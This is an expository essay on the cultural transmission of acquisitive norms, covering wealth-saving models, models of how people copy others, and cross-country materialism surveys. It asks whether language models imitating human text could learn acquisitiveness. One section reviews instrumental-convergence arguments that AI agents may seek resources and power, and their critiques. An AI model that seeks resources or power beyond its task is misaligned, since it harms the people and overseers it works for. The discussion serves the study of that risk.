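# Cultural transmission of acquisitive norms, in people and in language models trained on human text

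## Planning, evolved drives and culture as sources of the wish for wealth and power

Acquisitiveness is a disposition to gain and keep more wealth, possessions or power than present purposes require. Scholars have attributed it in people to the usefulness of money and power for almost any plan, to drives that evolved long before money existed, and to culture, meaning the beliefs and standards that people learn from parents, teachers, neighbours and the media. The cultural explanation may also apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from a vast amount of human writing. Many of the people in that writing want to be rich or powerful. If people can learn acquisitiveness from one another, a model that learns to imitate their text might learn it too.

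### A fortune beyond every plan

In December 1868 Andrew Carnegie was thirty-three and had an income of about $50,000 a year, two decades after starting work in a textile mill at $1.20 a week. In *Carnegie's Memo to Self*, he resolved to arrange his business within two years to secure that income and "beyond this never earn". He planned to give any surplus to benevolent purposes, study at Oxford and then buy control of a London newspaper. He wrote that amassing wealth was one of the worst kinds of idolatry and that much more of it would degrade him beyond recovery.

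Carnegie stayed in business for another thirty-two years. In 1901 he sold his steel company to J. P. Morgan for $480 million, according to American Heritage's *The Rich Man's Burden And How Andrew Carnegie Unloaded It*.

Planning, drive and culture could each explain Carnegie's pursuit of wealth, and a biography cannot show which explanation is right. He gave most of his fortune away, and in 1889 he argued in print that a rich man should live modestly and hold his surplus in trust for the public. His plans may simply have grown, although by then he had been earning more than his own limit for almost twenty years and had made few gifts. Drive is also a possible explanation, since he admitted in the memo that he had to "push inordinately" whatever he took up. He was also exposed to two cultures. His father and uncles were Scottish radicals who talked about history and politics, while he thought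 most of the successful men he met in business had no ambition except money. The memo reflects his uncles' values, although his career was closer to those of the businessmen.

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared the standard "life cycle" model, in which people save to pay for their own later spending, with four US surveys of household finances from 1983 to 1995. The model predicted far less wealth than the richest 1 percent held, even when it assumed unusually patient savers. It also requires people to spend down their wealth in old age, which the richest did not do. Saving for heirs did not explain the gap either. Only 2 percent of the richest households named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and essentially none of the wealthy elderly without children reported spending more than their income, though the surveys included few such people.

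Carroll's remedy was to assume that people get satisfaction from wealth itself. In the paper's worked example, a person with lifetime wealth *w* chooses spending *c* to maximise −1/*c* + ln(*w* − *c* + 1). The first term is the pleasure of spending, and the second is the pleasure of what remains unspent, which levels off more slowly. A person with one unit of wealth or less spends it all. A person with 10 units does best to spend about 2.9 and keep 71 percent, and a person with 100 units does best to keep about 90 percent. Even a modest liking for wealth is enough to produce this pattern, provided that it fades more slowly than the appeal of further spending.

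Carroll says explicitly that his model doesn't explain why people like wealth. Love of possession, status, power, pride in winning a game, and even the wish to endow a foundation would all produce practically the same saving. The data therefore count against the narrowest planning explanation but don't favor either drives or culture. Some of the testimony Carroll gathers points to culture. An associate of John D. Rockefeller recalled that the partners in Standard Oil made the profit motive a "religion", and that Rockefeller had "taught" it to them. This is one man's recollection, but it describes a learned motive rather than an instinct.

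### What evolution could have supplied

The desire for money is hard to explain by evolution because money is so recent. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, Lea and Webley (2006) note that it emerged within the last 3,000 years or so, too short a time for significant genetic adaptation, and that people from societies without money quickly start using it when they move to one that has it. They therefore rule out a "money instinct" and compare two other theories. On the tool theory, people want money only because, and only so far as, it buys things they already want. On the drug theory, money triggers older instincts without delivering the benefit for which they evolved, much as saccharin triggers the taste for sugar or a cardboard disc triggers courtship in a male Grayling butterfly. Lea and Webley conclude that the tool theory cannot account for everything people do with money. They think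 the instincts that money triggers include trading, which they derive from the exchange of favours, and playing with objects.

Lea and Webley raise a third possibility, that the attraction of money might be purely a creation of culture. They write that this would be the only option left if their biological account failed to convince, but they do not test it directly. They also hold that instincts always show themselves in culturally specified ways. This means that an evolved drive and cultural learning can both influence the same person, with the drive supplying some of the motivation and culture determining what counts as getting ahead.

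*Overearning* (2013), by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, tested whether people give up leisure to earn more than they need. Volunteers earned chocolates by listening to a harsh noise, some at a high rate and others at a low one. According to HuffPost, the high earners on average predicted that they could eat 3.75 chocolates, earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Both groups listened for about as long, which fits the researchers' explanation that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. In Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*, Hsee defends the artificial set-up on the grounds that it removes retirement, emergencies and heirs as reasons to keep earning, so if people still earn too much, the overearning is real.

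Planning is a poor explanation for the uneaten chocolates. HuffPost's article presents them as a sign of an instinct, but the experiment cannot show this, because the volunteers had lived for years among people who praise effort and disapprove of stopping early. A habit learned that way would produce the same result.

### Acquisitiveness, materialism and the work ethic

Everyday speech conflates acquisitiveness, which as defined above is an individual's disposition, with acquisitive norms, which are a group's shared standards that approve of gaining and accumulating, or demand it. A miser in a village that despises misers has the disposition without the norm. A dutiful heir who enlarges the family estate without enjoying it follows the norm but may hardly have the disposition.

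Greed is the closest thing to acquisitiveness that psychologists measure. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022) report in *Greed* that researchers agree that the desire to acquire more is greed's defining feature, but still dispute whether greed includes a wish to keep things. People can be greedy for food, sex or power as well as goods.

Materialism is a narrower concept, which means treating possessions and money as central to life, success and happiness. Richins and Dawson (1992) built the standard questionnaire around those three components in *A Consumer Values Orientation for Materialism and Its Measurement*. Hoyer and colleagues report that greed scores correlated with materialism scores at .55 and .64 in two samples, of 167 and 236 people. Squaring those correlations shows that the two measures share roughly 30 to 40 percent of their variation. A study of materialism is therefore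 only a partial guide to acquisitiveness, and a poor guide to the wish for power.

The work ethic, the belief that hard work is a duty or a good in itself, is distinct from the desire for possessions. *Relationships between work ethic and motivation to work* describes a syndrome of seven attitudes, including the conviction that work is the basic activity of life and a distaste for leisure and wasted time. Someone can hold all of these attitudes and care nothing for possessions, like a craftsman who works twelve hours a day, lives in two rooms and gives the rest of his earnings away. It is also possible to want expensive things and dislike work.

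Desire for money and willingness to work hard have also moved in opposite directions among American high school seniors. *Generational changes in materialism and work centrality, 1976-2007* (2013), by Jean Twenge and Tim Kasser, used survey answers from 355,296 of them. According to San Diego State University's *Today's Teens* (2013), the share who thought it important to have a lot of money rose from 48 percent in 1976–78 to 62 percent in 2005–07, while the share who admitted that they did not want to work hard rose from 25 to 39 percent. These figures compare graduating classes, so they do not prove that the same students wanted money and did not want to work hard. They are still a reason not to treat evidence about industriousness as evidence about the love of gain.

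### What would count as evidence for culture

Evidence that culture shapes acquisitiveness would ideally come from people who have the same biology and face the same incentives, but differ in acquisitiveness according to whom they learned from. Incentives are harder to hold constant than biology, because an acquisitive norm changes them. Where neighbours admire the rich, a shrewd planner who had absorbed no norm at all would still pursue wealth to gain their admiration. A difference between two countries could therefore reflect what people learned or just the incentives they face. The most informative cases are people who leave the place where they learned a norm, or grow up elsewhere with parents who learned it, and still follow it.

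Economists try to measure the effect of culture by comparing immigrant groups living in one country. The groups share its laws and markets but presumably differ in the culture that they or their parents brought with them. Fernández (2010) reviews these studies in *Does Culture Matter?* and thinks the method, if anything, understates culture's effect, since children learn from many sources besides their parents, and the parents may be untypical of the country they left. Bertoli and colleagues question this in *Migration and the epidemiological approach* (2025), because migrants are a self-selected group and studies that sort people by the ancestry they report may not understate the effect. Children also inherit genes from the parents who teach them, so these studies may not separate cultural from genetic inheritance.

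### Whether any goal gives a reason to gather resources

Planning could make an agent acquisitive even if it had no upbringing and no evolved drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this idea, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives earning money as an example of such an aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that agents will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful for many goals, since an agent has several goals at once and some of them restrain the others. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no risk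 of being caught, out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. Arguments about AI catastrophe need a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of this claim do not establish it. One of them is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which shows, roughly, that if one shuffles an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open. Thorstad objects that counting shuffled versions tells us little about an agent whose training gave it some values and not others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it can predict much without knowledge of the agent's final goals, unless the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute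 power.

If that is right, much depends on what an agent has learned to want and to refuse, and a language model first learns this from text.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token, or short piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model through a huge corpus of books, websites, forum posts and computer code. At each point, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts the numbers slightly to make that penalty smaller. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, grammar and facts. It also learns a good deal about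 the people who write, because a miser and a nun finish a sentence about coins differently, and the rest of the page usually shows which of them is speaking.

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. It will probably continue the opening of a tycoon's memoir in the tycoon's voice, and it will probably praise poverty if the text opens as a monastic rule.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on sample conversations, then have it write answers that people or other models rate, and adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. They also give it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and reward success.

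A persona is a character, human or artificial, that a model can simulate because such characters appear in its training text. The polite assistant that users meet is one of many such personas. According to a view called the persona selection model, post-training works largely by selecting and refining this persona.

The question of whether a model could be acquisitive "independent of training pressures" is therefore misleading if taken literally, because models learn to imitate through training, and pretraining consists almost entirely of imitation. The phrase is useful if it means independent of rewards for succeeding at tasks. The pretraining penalty follows the same formula whether the author of a passage is greedy or generous, and it never rewards the model for gaining anything.

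Acquisitive behaviour in a language model could come from imitation, planning or reinforcement. The model could be imitating the people and characters in its training text, working out that a task calls for acquiring something, or repeating behaviour because gaining things repeatedly brought task rewards. An AI trading agent that hoards cash might do so for any of these reasons, and finding out which requires tests designed for that purpose.

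## Theory: how norms about wealth pass from person to person

People, unlike a language model in pretraining, are selective about whom they learn from, and some of their teachers try much harder than others. Since the 1970s, biologists, anthropologists and economists have built mathematical models of this process. The models show which norms would spread under stated assumptions and whether a norm needs support from evolved drives or incentives to last, but they cannot prove that anyone learned to love money from other people.

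### Whom people copy

The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) sorted cultural learning by the relation between teacher and learner. Transmission is vertical when people learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other members of their parents' generation, and horizontal when they learn from peers (*Cultural Evolution*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A norm about wealth can spread by any of these routes. A girl might hear from her father that debt is shameful, from a teacher that ambition is a virtue, and from her classmates that her shoes are too cheap. The routes differ in speed, and peers can spread a norm through a school in one term.

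Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, added that people copy selectively. One bias they describe is conformity, in which people adopt the most common view at a rate higher than its share of the population. Suppose that each young person asks three randomly chosen adults whether it is admirable to get rich, and adopts the majority answer. If a share *p* of adults say yes, the share of young people who agree is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If 60 percent of adults hold the view, about 65 percent of the next generation will hold it, and if 40 percent do, about 35 percent will. Two towns with the same biology and the same economy could end up with opposite norms just because most adults in one town, but not in the other, started out admiring people for getting rich.

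People may also copy those whom others respect. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection favoured learners who could compare possible teachers and copy the most successful. These learners also evolved a tendency to ingratiate themselves with their chosen teachers, so that they could stay close and learn more. This deference is voluntary, unlike submission to a bully, and it helps later learners decide whom to copy. A hunter's catch on a single day depends heavily on luck, so a newcomer may choose a better teacher by noticing whom everyone else watches than by comparing one day's catches.

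In *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) distinguish success bias, where learners rely on direct evidence of competence, from prestige bias, where they rely on indirect signs. Their review finds mixed evidence for prestige bias. In a computer game by Atkisson and colleagues (2012), players designed arrowheads for virtual hunting and could see how long others had looked at each rival design. They tended to copy the designs that had drawn the most attention. When the game later showed them the actual scores too, they used both cues about equally, although attention did not track success. But Chudek and colleagues (2016) found that children aged two to seven copied an adult's pointless actions on a puzzle box just as often when bystanders had ignored her as when they had watched her closely. Ethnographies also contain little evidence that people preferentially copy the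 prestigious, though earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it. The tasks in both experiments are also very different from forming beliefs about money.

### When the rich serve as examples

Learners often cannot tell which of a successful person's habits brought the success. A good hunter makes good bows, sleeps well and wears a charm, and the safest policy may be to copy all of it. The online tutorial *Model 4* simulates what happens next. If people with trait A are 1 + *s* times as likely as others to serve as examples, the trait's share rises in one generation from *p* to

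*p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*).

With *s* = 0.1, a trait that starts at 1 percent takes about 48 generations to reach half the population. The tutorial then adds a trait X that has no effect on success. At the start, 95 percent of the people with A also have X, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Because learners copy both traits from the same person, X spreads with A, rising from about 6 percent of the population to about 95 percent. Without the initial link, X only drifts at random.

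An acquisitive norm could spread through people copying the rich, even if the norm never made anyone rich. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, ten are rich because their grandparents happened to own land by the harbour. Five of the ten believe that one should never stop accumulating wealth, and so do 18 of the other 90, which makes 23 percent of the town. Young people judge success by visible wealth, and are five times as likely to copy any given rich adult as any given poorer one. The share of them who copy a believer is then (5 × 5 + 18) / (5 × 10 + 90), or 31 percent. With this bias toward copying the rich, the norm spreads if believers are more common among the rich than among the rest, whatever the reason.

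The gain would fade if the norm and wealth stopped being connected. That might happen in this town, since nobody acquires harbour land by copying its owner. But visible wealth tends to renew the connection, because people who approve of accumulating keep what they get. Suppose two merchants earn the same amount, but one builds a mansion and the other quietly gives most of his money away. A young person who judges merchants by their houses will copy the one with the mansion, although both did equally well in business.

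Wealth signals success only to people who already value it. Jiménez and Mesoudi include wealth, prestige goods and suits among the cues people use to judge success, but point out that a suit might count against its wearer in the punk rock scene. Generosity can also bring prestige, and in some societies it is a main way to gain it. Learners may copy a person's standard of success along with their behaviour. Boyd and Richerson (1985) showed that when people copy both, each can push the other to extremes, and suggested yam growing in Micronesia as an example. People who imitate the rich would likewise learn to admire wealth, and would pass on to their children an even narrower idea of whom to imitate.

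### Parents who try harder when outnumbered

Conformity and copying the successful both tend to eliminate minority views. Yet most societies contain people who live to get ahead alongside others who find that vulgar. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier explained how both attitudes can last by assuming that parents choose to teach their children values and that doing so takes effort. Their basic model is in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001).

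Each family in the model has one parent and one child. A share *q* of parents hold trait *a*, here the norm that one should accumulate, and the others hold trait *b*, the norm that enough is enough. Parents with *a* pass it on directly with probability *d_a*, and parents with *b* pass theirs on with probability *d_b*. If a parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random, who holds *a* with probability *q*. The child of an *a* parent therefore ends up with *a* with probability *d_a* + (1 − *d_a*)*q*. The child of a *b* parent can acquire *a* only if the parent fails and the random adult holds it, which has probability (1 − *d_b*)*q*. Weighting each probability by the share of families it applies to gives the share of the next generation that holds *a*:

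*q′* = *q*[*d_a* + (1 − *d_a*)*q*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d_b*)*q*.

After multiplying out, the terms without *d_a* or *d_b* add up to *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is just *q*. What remains is the difference between the two success rates, multiplied by *q*(1 − *q*):

*q′* = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*d_a* − *d_b*).

Suppose that 200 families in 1,000 hold the acquisitive norm, so *q* = 0.2, and that *d_a* = 0.6 and *d_b* = 0.4. The 200 acquisitive parents pass their norm to 120 of their children, and 16 of the other 80 pick it up from other adults. Of the 800 children of contented parents, 480 don't adopt their parents' norm and copy a random adult instead, and 96 of them copy an acquisitive one. The total is 232, or *q′* = 0.232, which matches 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.2. If the two success rates never change, the acquisitive norm's share passes one half in the eighth generation, and the norm eventually spreads to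 everyone.

Bisin and Verdier's main innovation was to let the success rates respond to circumstances. They assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own tastes, and so want children who resemble them. Let Δ stand for how much a parent minds having a child of the other type, and suppose that a success rate of *d* takes *d*²/2 in effort. Effort makes a difference only when the child would otherwise have copied someone of the other type. For an *a* parent, this happens with probability 1 − *q*. Per unit, a small increase in *d* therefore brings a benefit of (1 − *q*)Δ and takes *d* in extra effort, so the parent does best where *d* = (1 − *q*)Δ. If Δ = 1 for everybody, *d_a* = 1 − *q* and, by the same reasoning, *d_b* = *q*.

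Putting these values into the equation gives

*q′* = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*q*).

When 20 percent of parents are acquisitive, they pass their norm directly to 80 percent of their children, while contented parents pass theirs directly to 20 percent. The acquisitive share rises to 29.6 percent in the next generation. If it starts at 80 percent instead, acquisitive parents try less hard and the share falls to 70.4 percent. When the acquisitive share, *q*, is 0.5, both groups try equally hard and the shares stop changing. A society in which everyone agreed would also stay as it was, but the arrival of even a few dissenters would start it moving towards one half. When the two groups differ in how much they mind their children adopting the other norm, the acquisitive share settles at Δ*_a* / (Δ*_a* + Δ*_b*). If acquisitive parents mind twice as much as contented ones, the acquisitive end up as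 two thirds of the population.

The conformist rule of asking three adults and following the majority gives *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is this equation with the sign of the last bracket reversed. Parents who push back against the majority therefore preserve disagreement, shrinking the majority by as much as conformists would enlarge it at the same *p*.

The result depends on parents making less effort as their norm becomes more common. Bisin and Verdier (2023) note in their later review, *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, that they also studied processes in which parents make more effort as their norm becomes more common, and that these push society towards uniformity. Acquisitive parents could plausibly behave this way, for example if they invest in the right school and the right friends only where plenty of both exist.

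Bisin and Verdier had already applied their approach to something close to acquisitiveness. In *On the cultural transmission of preferences for social status* (1998), some people care only about what they consume, while others also care about consuming more than average. Status seekers spend more on the status good when the average rises, so each additional status seeker leads the others to spend more. Parents of both types try harder to pass on their own preferences when they expect status seeking to become more common. Parents who don't seek status fear that a status-seeking child would live even less like them, while status-seeking parents fear that a child who doesn't seek status would be left further behind. Both types still survive in the long run. In one worked case, a tax on the status good also changes what people value, reducing the long-run share who want status.

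The 1998 paper says its authors knew of no direct empirical analysis of how such transmission works. In the model, what parents pass on depends on what they approve of, which need not be what makes people richer. A norm can therefore survive even if it leaves its followers no richer than anyone else.

### Trades that rewarded patience

Parents might also instil values that suit the life their children are likely to lead, even if the parents don't hold those values themselves. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) build a model on this assumption in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* to explain why British industrialists came mostly from the middle class and not from the much richer landowners. Parents in the model judge a child's life by the child's own preferences, and they can instil patience, a taste for leisure, or neither.

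Patience is the weight *B* that an adult gives to the later half of working life; the earlier half gets 1 − *B*. People cannot borrow or save, so someone who earns *w*₁ when young and *w*₂ when old gets utility of (1 − *B*) log *w*₁ + *B* log *w*₂ from those earnings. In the paper's simulation, a labourer earns about 1.4 in each period, while an artisan earns 1 when young and 2 when old. Counting only their own earnings, people with *B* above about 0.49 are therefore better off as artisans. Each unit increase in a child's *B* raises the child's utility by log(*w*₂/*w*₁), which is about 0.69 for a future artisan and zero for a future labourer.

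Artisans therefore have a reason to teach their children patience that labourers lack. Patient children are more likely to choose a trade with a long apprenticeship, which gives them a reason to teach patience to their own children. Over the generations, families that began with identical tastes come to have different ones. If people could borrow freely against later earnings, the reason to match patience to a trade would disappear, so Doepke and Zilibotti expect smaller differences between classes in countries with developed credit markets.

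The taste for work depends instead on whether a family lives by its labour. Artisans and labourers both do, so neither group gains much from teaching its children to enjoy free time. Landowners collect rent whether they work or not, and their children will have leisure to fill with music or fox hunting. Artisans were both patient and used to work, so they were the first to take advantage when industrial investment became profitable. Doepke and Zilibotti cite a study of the founders of large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, which found that 85 percent came from the middle class and 2.3 percent from the peerage and gentry.

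The same model predicts that business success undermines itself. The founder's grandchildren can live partly on profits, so their parents have less reason to teach them hard work and more reason to teach them refined leisure. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a declining merchant family, and quote Andrew Carnegie's view that wealth "deadens the talents and energies" of children. They think the poor record of third-generation owners counts against a purely genetic account of business drive. That record is weaker evidence that tastes changed, because in their own equations a person with rents works less than one without, even when both have the same taste for leisure. Idle heirs may therefore be responding only to their income.

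The theory doesn't require anyone to love wealth. The artisan saves because he values his later years, and a patient person with no interest in possessions would do the same. The theory is about parents planning for their children. In a stable economy, an observer could hardly distinguish an inherited habit of thrift from a sensible response to the artisan's trade. Culture makes a visible difference when conditions change and people still act on values that suited their grandparents. The artisans had become patient under the old economy, and their patience happened to be far more valuable in the new one.

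### Minds that reshape what they receive

In the models so far, a norm passes intact from one person to another. The anthropologist Dan Sperber (1996) argued that this rarely happens. People hear a few remarks or watch a few actions, and each person reconstructs the idea behind them using what they already find natural. These reconstructions tend to shift towards the same versions, which Sperber called attractors. For example, if a preacher tells his congregation to work hard and never enjoy the proceeds, many of them may remember the message as God wanting them to get rich. If the wish for wealth or rank is an evolved drive, an acquisitive norm might spread because people keep reconstructing it, with little help from whoever taught it.

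In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) argue that social learning can be important even though copying may be very inaccurate. One of their examples is the belief about how to divide a crop fairly between landowner and tenant. Farmers in Illinois overwhelmingly use either an equal split or two shares to one, perhaps because simple ratios are easier to remember. Henrich and Boyd simulate a population of 200 in which each person's belief can take any value from 0 to 1, with strong attractors at both ends. A learner moves halfway to the nearer attractor at every step, and people with higher values are up to 5 percent more likely to be copied. Within a few rounds almost everyone is close to 0 or 1. After that, the attractors keep beliefs near 0 or 1 but don't affect which of the two spreads, so the weak bias in copying gradually moves the whole population to 1.

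In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) reply that this result comes from treating attraction as deterministic. In the simulation, a belief on one side of the dividing line always moves towards the same end. If attraction only makes some changes more likely than others, a few people will keep crossing the line, and both attraction and selective copying will affect the outcome.

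A hypothetical example shows why their argument is plausible. Suppose one in ten learners who hear a norm of contentment turn it into a norm of accumulation, and one in fifty who hear a norm of accumulation make the opposite mistake. If people copy without bias, the acquisitive norm settles at 83 percent of the population. If they are 5 percent more likely to copy a contented person than an acquisitive one, it settles at about 77 percent. The copying bias makes the acquisitive norm less common, but the errors keep it in the majority.

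Acerbi and de Courson, in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, find that even a mild preference determines where a culture settles if the preference keeps the same direction and the social influence acting alongside it has none. If prestigious people sometimes favour display and sometimes restraint, copying them has no fixed direction, and a slight but universal liking for being richer than one's neighbours would prevail in the long run. Copying people for their visible wealth, however, consistently favours acquisition, so it could reinforce that liking or even produce the same result without it.

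For norms about wealth, this dispute depends largely on how many attractors there are. Henrich and Boyd's argument works only if there are at least two. If accumulation is the only norm that human minds find natural, every society should move towards it, and teachers can only speed up or delay the change. But people also readily grasp the ideas that food should be shared equally and that a great man gives feasts, and these may be attractors too. In that case, evolved psychology narrows the options to a few norms, and social learning strongly influences which of them a society adopts.

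### How separate a source culture can be

These theories differ in how far they treat culture as an independent cause. In Doepke and Zilibotti's account, norms respond to incentives after a delay, and culture is a separate cause only during that delay. If there is a single strong attractor, culture is mainly the channel through which an evolved drive affects behaviour. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents can sustain a norm without support from incentives or an evolved drive, but the population reaches the same mix of norms wherever it starts. A lasting difference between two countries would then have to come from how much parents in each country mind their children adopting a different norm, which itself needs explaining.

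History can affect norms about wealth most when people conform or copy the rich. Under conformity, a small difference in the distant past can determine which norm a society has now. If young people imitate the rich, their norms can depend heavily on what the rich of an earlier generation happened to believe.

Culture is separate from the other sources of acquisitiveness only by degree, even where history has a large effect. Sperber and Claidière (2008) argue in *Defining and explaining culture* that there is no boundary between individual and cultural information, and that ideas and practices are cultural to a greater or lesser extent. One can ask how much weaker a man's wish for a bigger house would have been if he had learned from different people, but it makes little sense to ask whether the wish is evolved or learned.

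## Surveys, twins and migrants: how materialism varies and who passes it on

Most of the evidence on how much people want wealth comes from questionnaires. Researchers compare the answers across countries, across generations and between twins. Economists have also studied how much immigrants save, a measure that relies less on how people describe their own values.

### What the questionnaires ask

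Respondents to Richins and Dawson's questionnaire, now called the Material Values Scale, rate how far they agree with a set of statements. The success items include "some of the most important achievements in life include acquiring material possessions", according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Ahuvia & Wong (1995)*. The centrality items concern the place of possessions in daily life, and agreeing with one of them, "I usually buy only the things I need", counts against materialism. The happiness items measure whether people think owning more would improve their lives. When Richins and Dawson tested the scale, high scorers wanted larger incomes than low scorers did, and cared more about financial security and less about relationships.

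In the 1990s the psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan developed the Aspiration Index, a questionnaire in which people rate the importance of life goals such as being very wealthy, having close friends and helping others. Researchers often measure materialism as the importance of money relative to the other goals, so that a person who rates everything highly does not count as a materialist. *Associations between two conceptualizations of materialism and subjective wellbeing in China* distinguishes the two instruments because one measures beliefs about possessions and the other measures aspirations.

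The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten types. His questionnaire describes imaginary people and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. People who score high on power want to be rich and to have others obey them, while people who score high on achievement want to be successful and admired for their abilities. Power is the closest of the ten to acquisitiveness because it covers the desire for money, though it also covers control over people.

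The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used "materialist" in a different sense, to describe people's political priorities. He asked people to choose the most important goals for their country. He classed those who chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices as materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government as postmaterialists. Someone who cares little for possessions could therefore be a materialist on this index if they worry about rising prices. Ger and Belk (1996), in *Cross-cultural differences in materialism*, object that the index has little apparent connection with materialism as consumer researchers define it.

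### Why the same questions can fail in another language

Many questionnaires include reversed items, like the one about buying only what one needs, to catch people who agree with everything. Wong, Rindfleisch and Burroughs (2003) gave the Material Values Scale to adults in the United States, Singapore, Thailand, Japan and Korea, and concluded that mixing ordinary and reversed statements made the scale unsuitable for comparing cultures. They suggested replacing the statements with neutral questions.

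The problem is awkward to fix because reversed items make the total score fairer but also make the answers look inconsistent. The 13-item version of the scale has five reversed items. Suppose two women have the same views about money, but one tends to agree with any statement and the other tends to disagree. If the first answers 4 out of 5 throughout and the second answers 2, they average 3.2 and 2.8 after the researchers flip the reversed items. If all 13 statements had pointed the same way, they would have averaged 4 and 2, and a habit of agreeing would have looked like a large difference in materialism. With the reversed items, however, each woman seems materialistic on some items and unmaterialistic on others.

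Recent Chinese studies have had similar problems. In *Associations between social support and central components of adolescent materialism* (2026), the usual three-part structure of success, centrality and happiness fitted the answers badly, scoring 0.76 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. *Materialism and Subjective Well-Being Among Chinese Higher Vocational College Students* (2026) reports 0.94 on the same index, but its model included an extra factor for the reversed wording. The samples also differ, so the extra factor may not explain the whole improvement.

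The scale's total score is more reliable than the scores for its three parts. *Materialism Profiles Across Levels of Subjective Family Economic Status* (2026) reports an internal consistency (how consistently people answer related items, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for the total but only 0.49 to 0.55 for the parts. A claim that people in one country link possessions to success while people in another link them to happiness therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim about overall materialism.

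### Which countries score high

Ger and Belk compared 1,496 business students in twelve countries. They adapted an older scale by Belk, with 21 items about unwillingness to share, possessiveness, envy and a tendency to keep souvenirs and other things. Totals can range from 21 to 105. These are the averages for six of the countries:

| Country | Students | Unwillingness to share | Envy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
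| Romania | 69 | 24.6 | 13.4 | 63.1 |
| United States | 228 | 22.7 | 14.2 | 61.1 |
| Germany | 103 | 22.3 | 13.9 | 59.2 |
| Turkey | 357 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 59.1 |
| India | 31 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 57.7 |
| Sweden | 70 | 20.1 | 11.9 | 53.2 |

Romania's average of 63 was the highest of the twelve countries, and Sweden's was the lowest. But 63 is the midpoint of the scale, so even the Romanians were neutral on balance. Similar totals can also come from different traits. Turkish and German students had almost the same total, although the Turks were the most generous group in the study and also the most envious. Sweden's average was reliably lower than those of only four countries: Romania, the United States, New Zealand and Ukraine, so the order of the countries in the middle means little.

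Wealth does not explain the ranking. The United States scored high and Sweden low, and among the poorer countries Romania scored high and India low. Ger and Belk suggest that materialism rises when a society changes quickly, because people become unsure of their standing and try to establish it through what they own. They thought of this explanation after seeing the scores and had no measure of social change to test it with. Their best support comes from Germany, where the average was 54.0 in a sample taken shortly before reunification and 60.4 in one taken afterward.

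Poverty is still a serious rival explanation for the high scores in Romania and Ukraine. Romanians had just been through 15 years of rationed food, heat and water under Nicolae Ceaușescu. When Ger and Belk asked students which products they wanted or felt bad about not owning, only Romanians and Ukrainians listed basics such as food, water and furniture. People can want these things after years of shortages without having learned an acquisitive norm. India's low score is only weak evidence against poverty as a general explanation, because it comes from 31 students in Bombay who were probably more privileged relative to their society than the Swedish students were relative to theirs.

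Countries also differ in how embarrassing it is to admit to materialism. In Ger and Belk's discussion groups, Americans were the most likely to describe materialism as excessive and as a weakness, and Romanians were the least likely. Romanians also thought that almost everyone in their country was becoming a materialist. Students who think the love of possessions is shameful will presumably admit to less of it, so differences in frankness may explain part of the gap between countries' scores. The scores would then be a worse measure of acquisitiveness, but they would still be evidence about acquisitive norms, because what people are embarrassed to admit depends on what those around them approve of.

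The scores were also only loosely related to the students' other answers. Ger and Belk asked them which of 20 goods and services, such as a car or air travel, were necessities. The correlation between materialism and the share of items a student called necessities was 0.17, so each accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

### Why power ranks so low

People in most societies say that power matters little to them. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in dozens of countries ranked Schwartz's ten values and found broad agreement. Kindness to those close to them, independence and concern for everyone's welfare usually ranked highest, and power usually ranked last. Sandy and colleagues, in *Normative data for the Twenty-Item Values Inventory (TwIVI)*, report a similar order among 29,408 people who filled in a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Power averaged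 3.36, the second lowest after tradition, while independence averaged 4.48. Achievement came sixth, at 3.73. Men rated power only slightly higher than women did, at 3.40 against 3.33.

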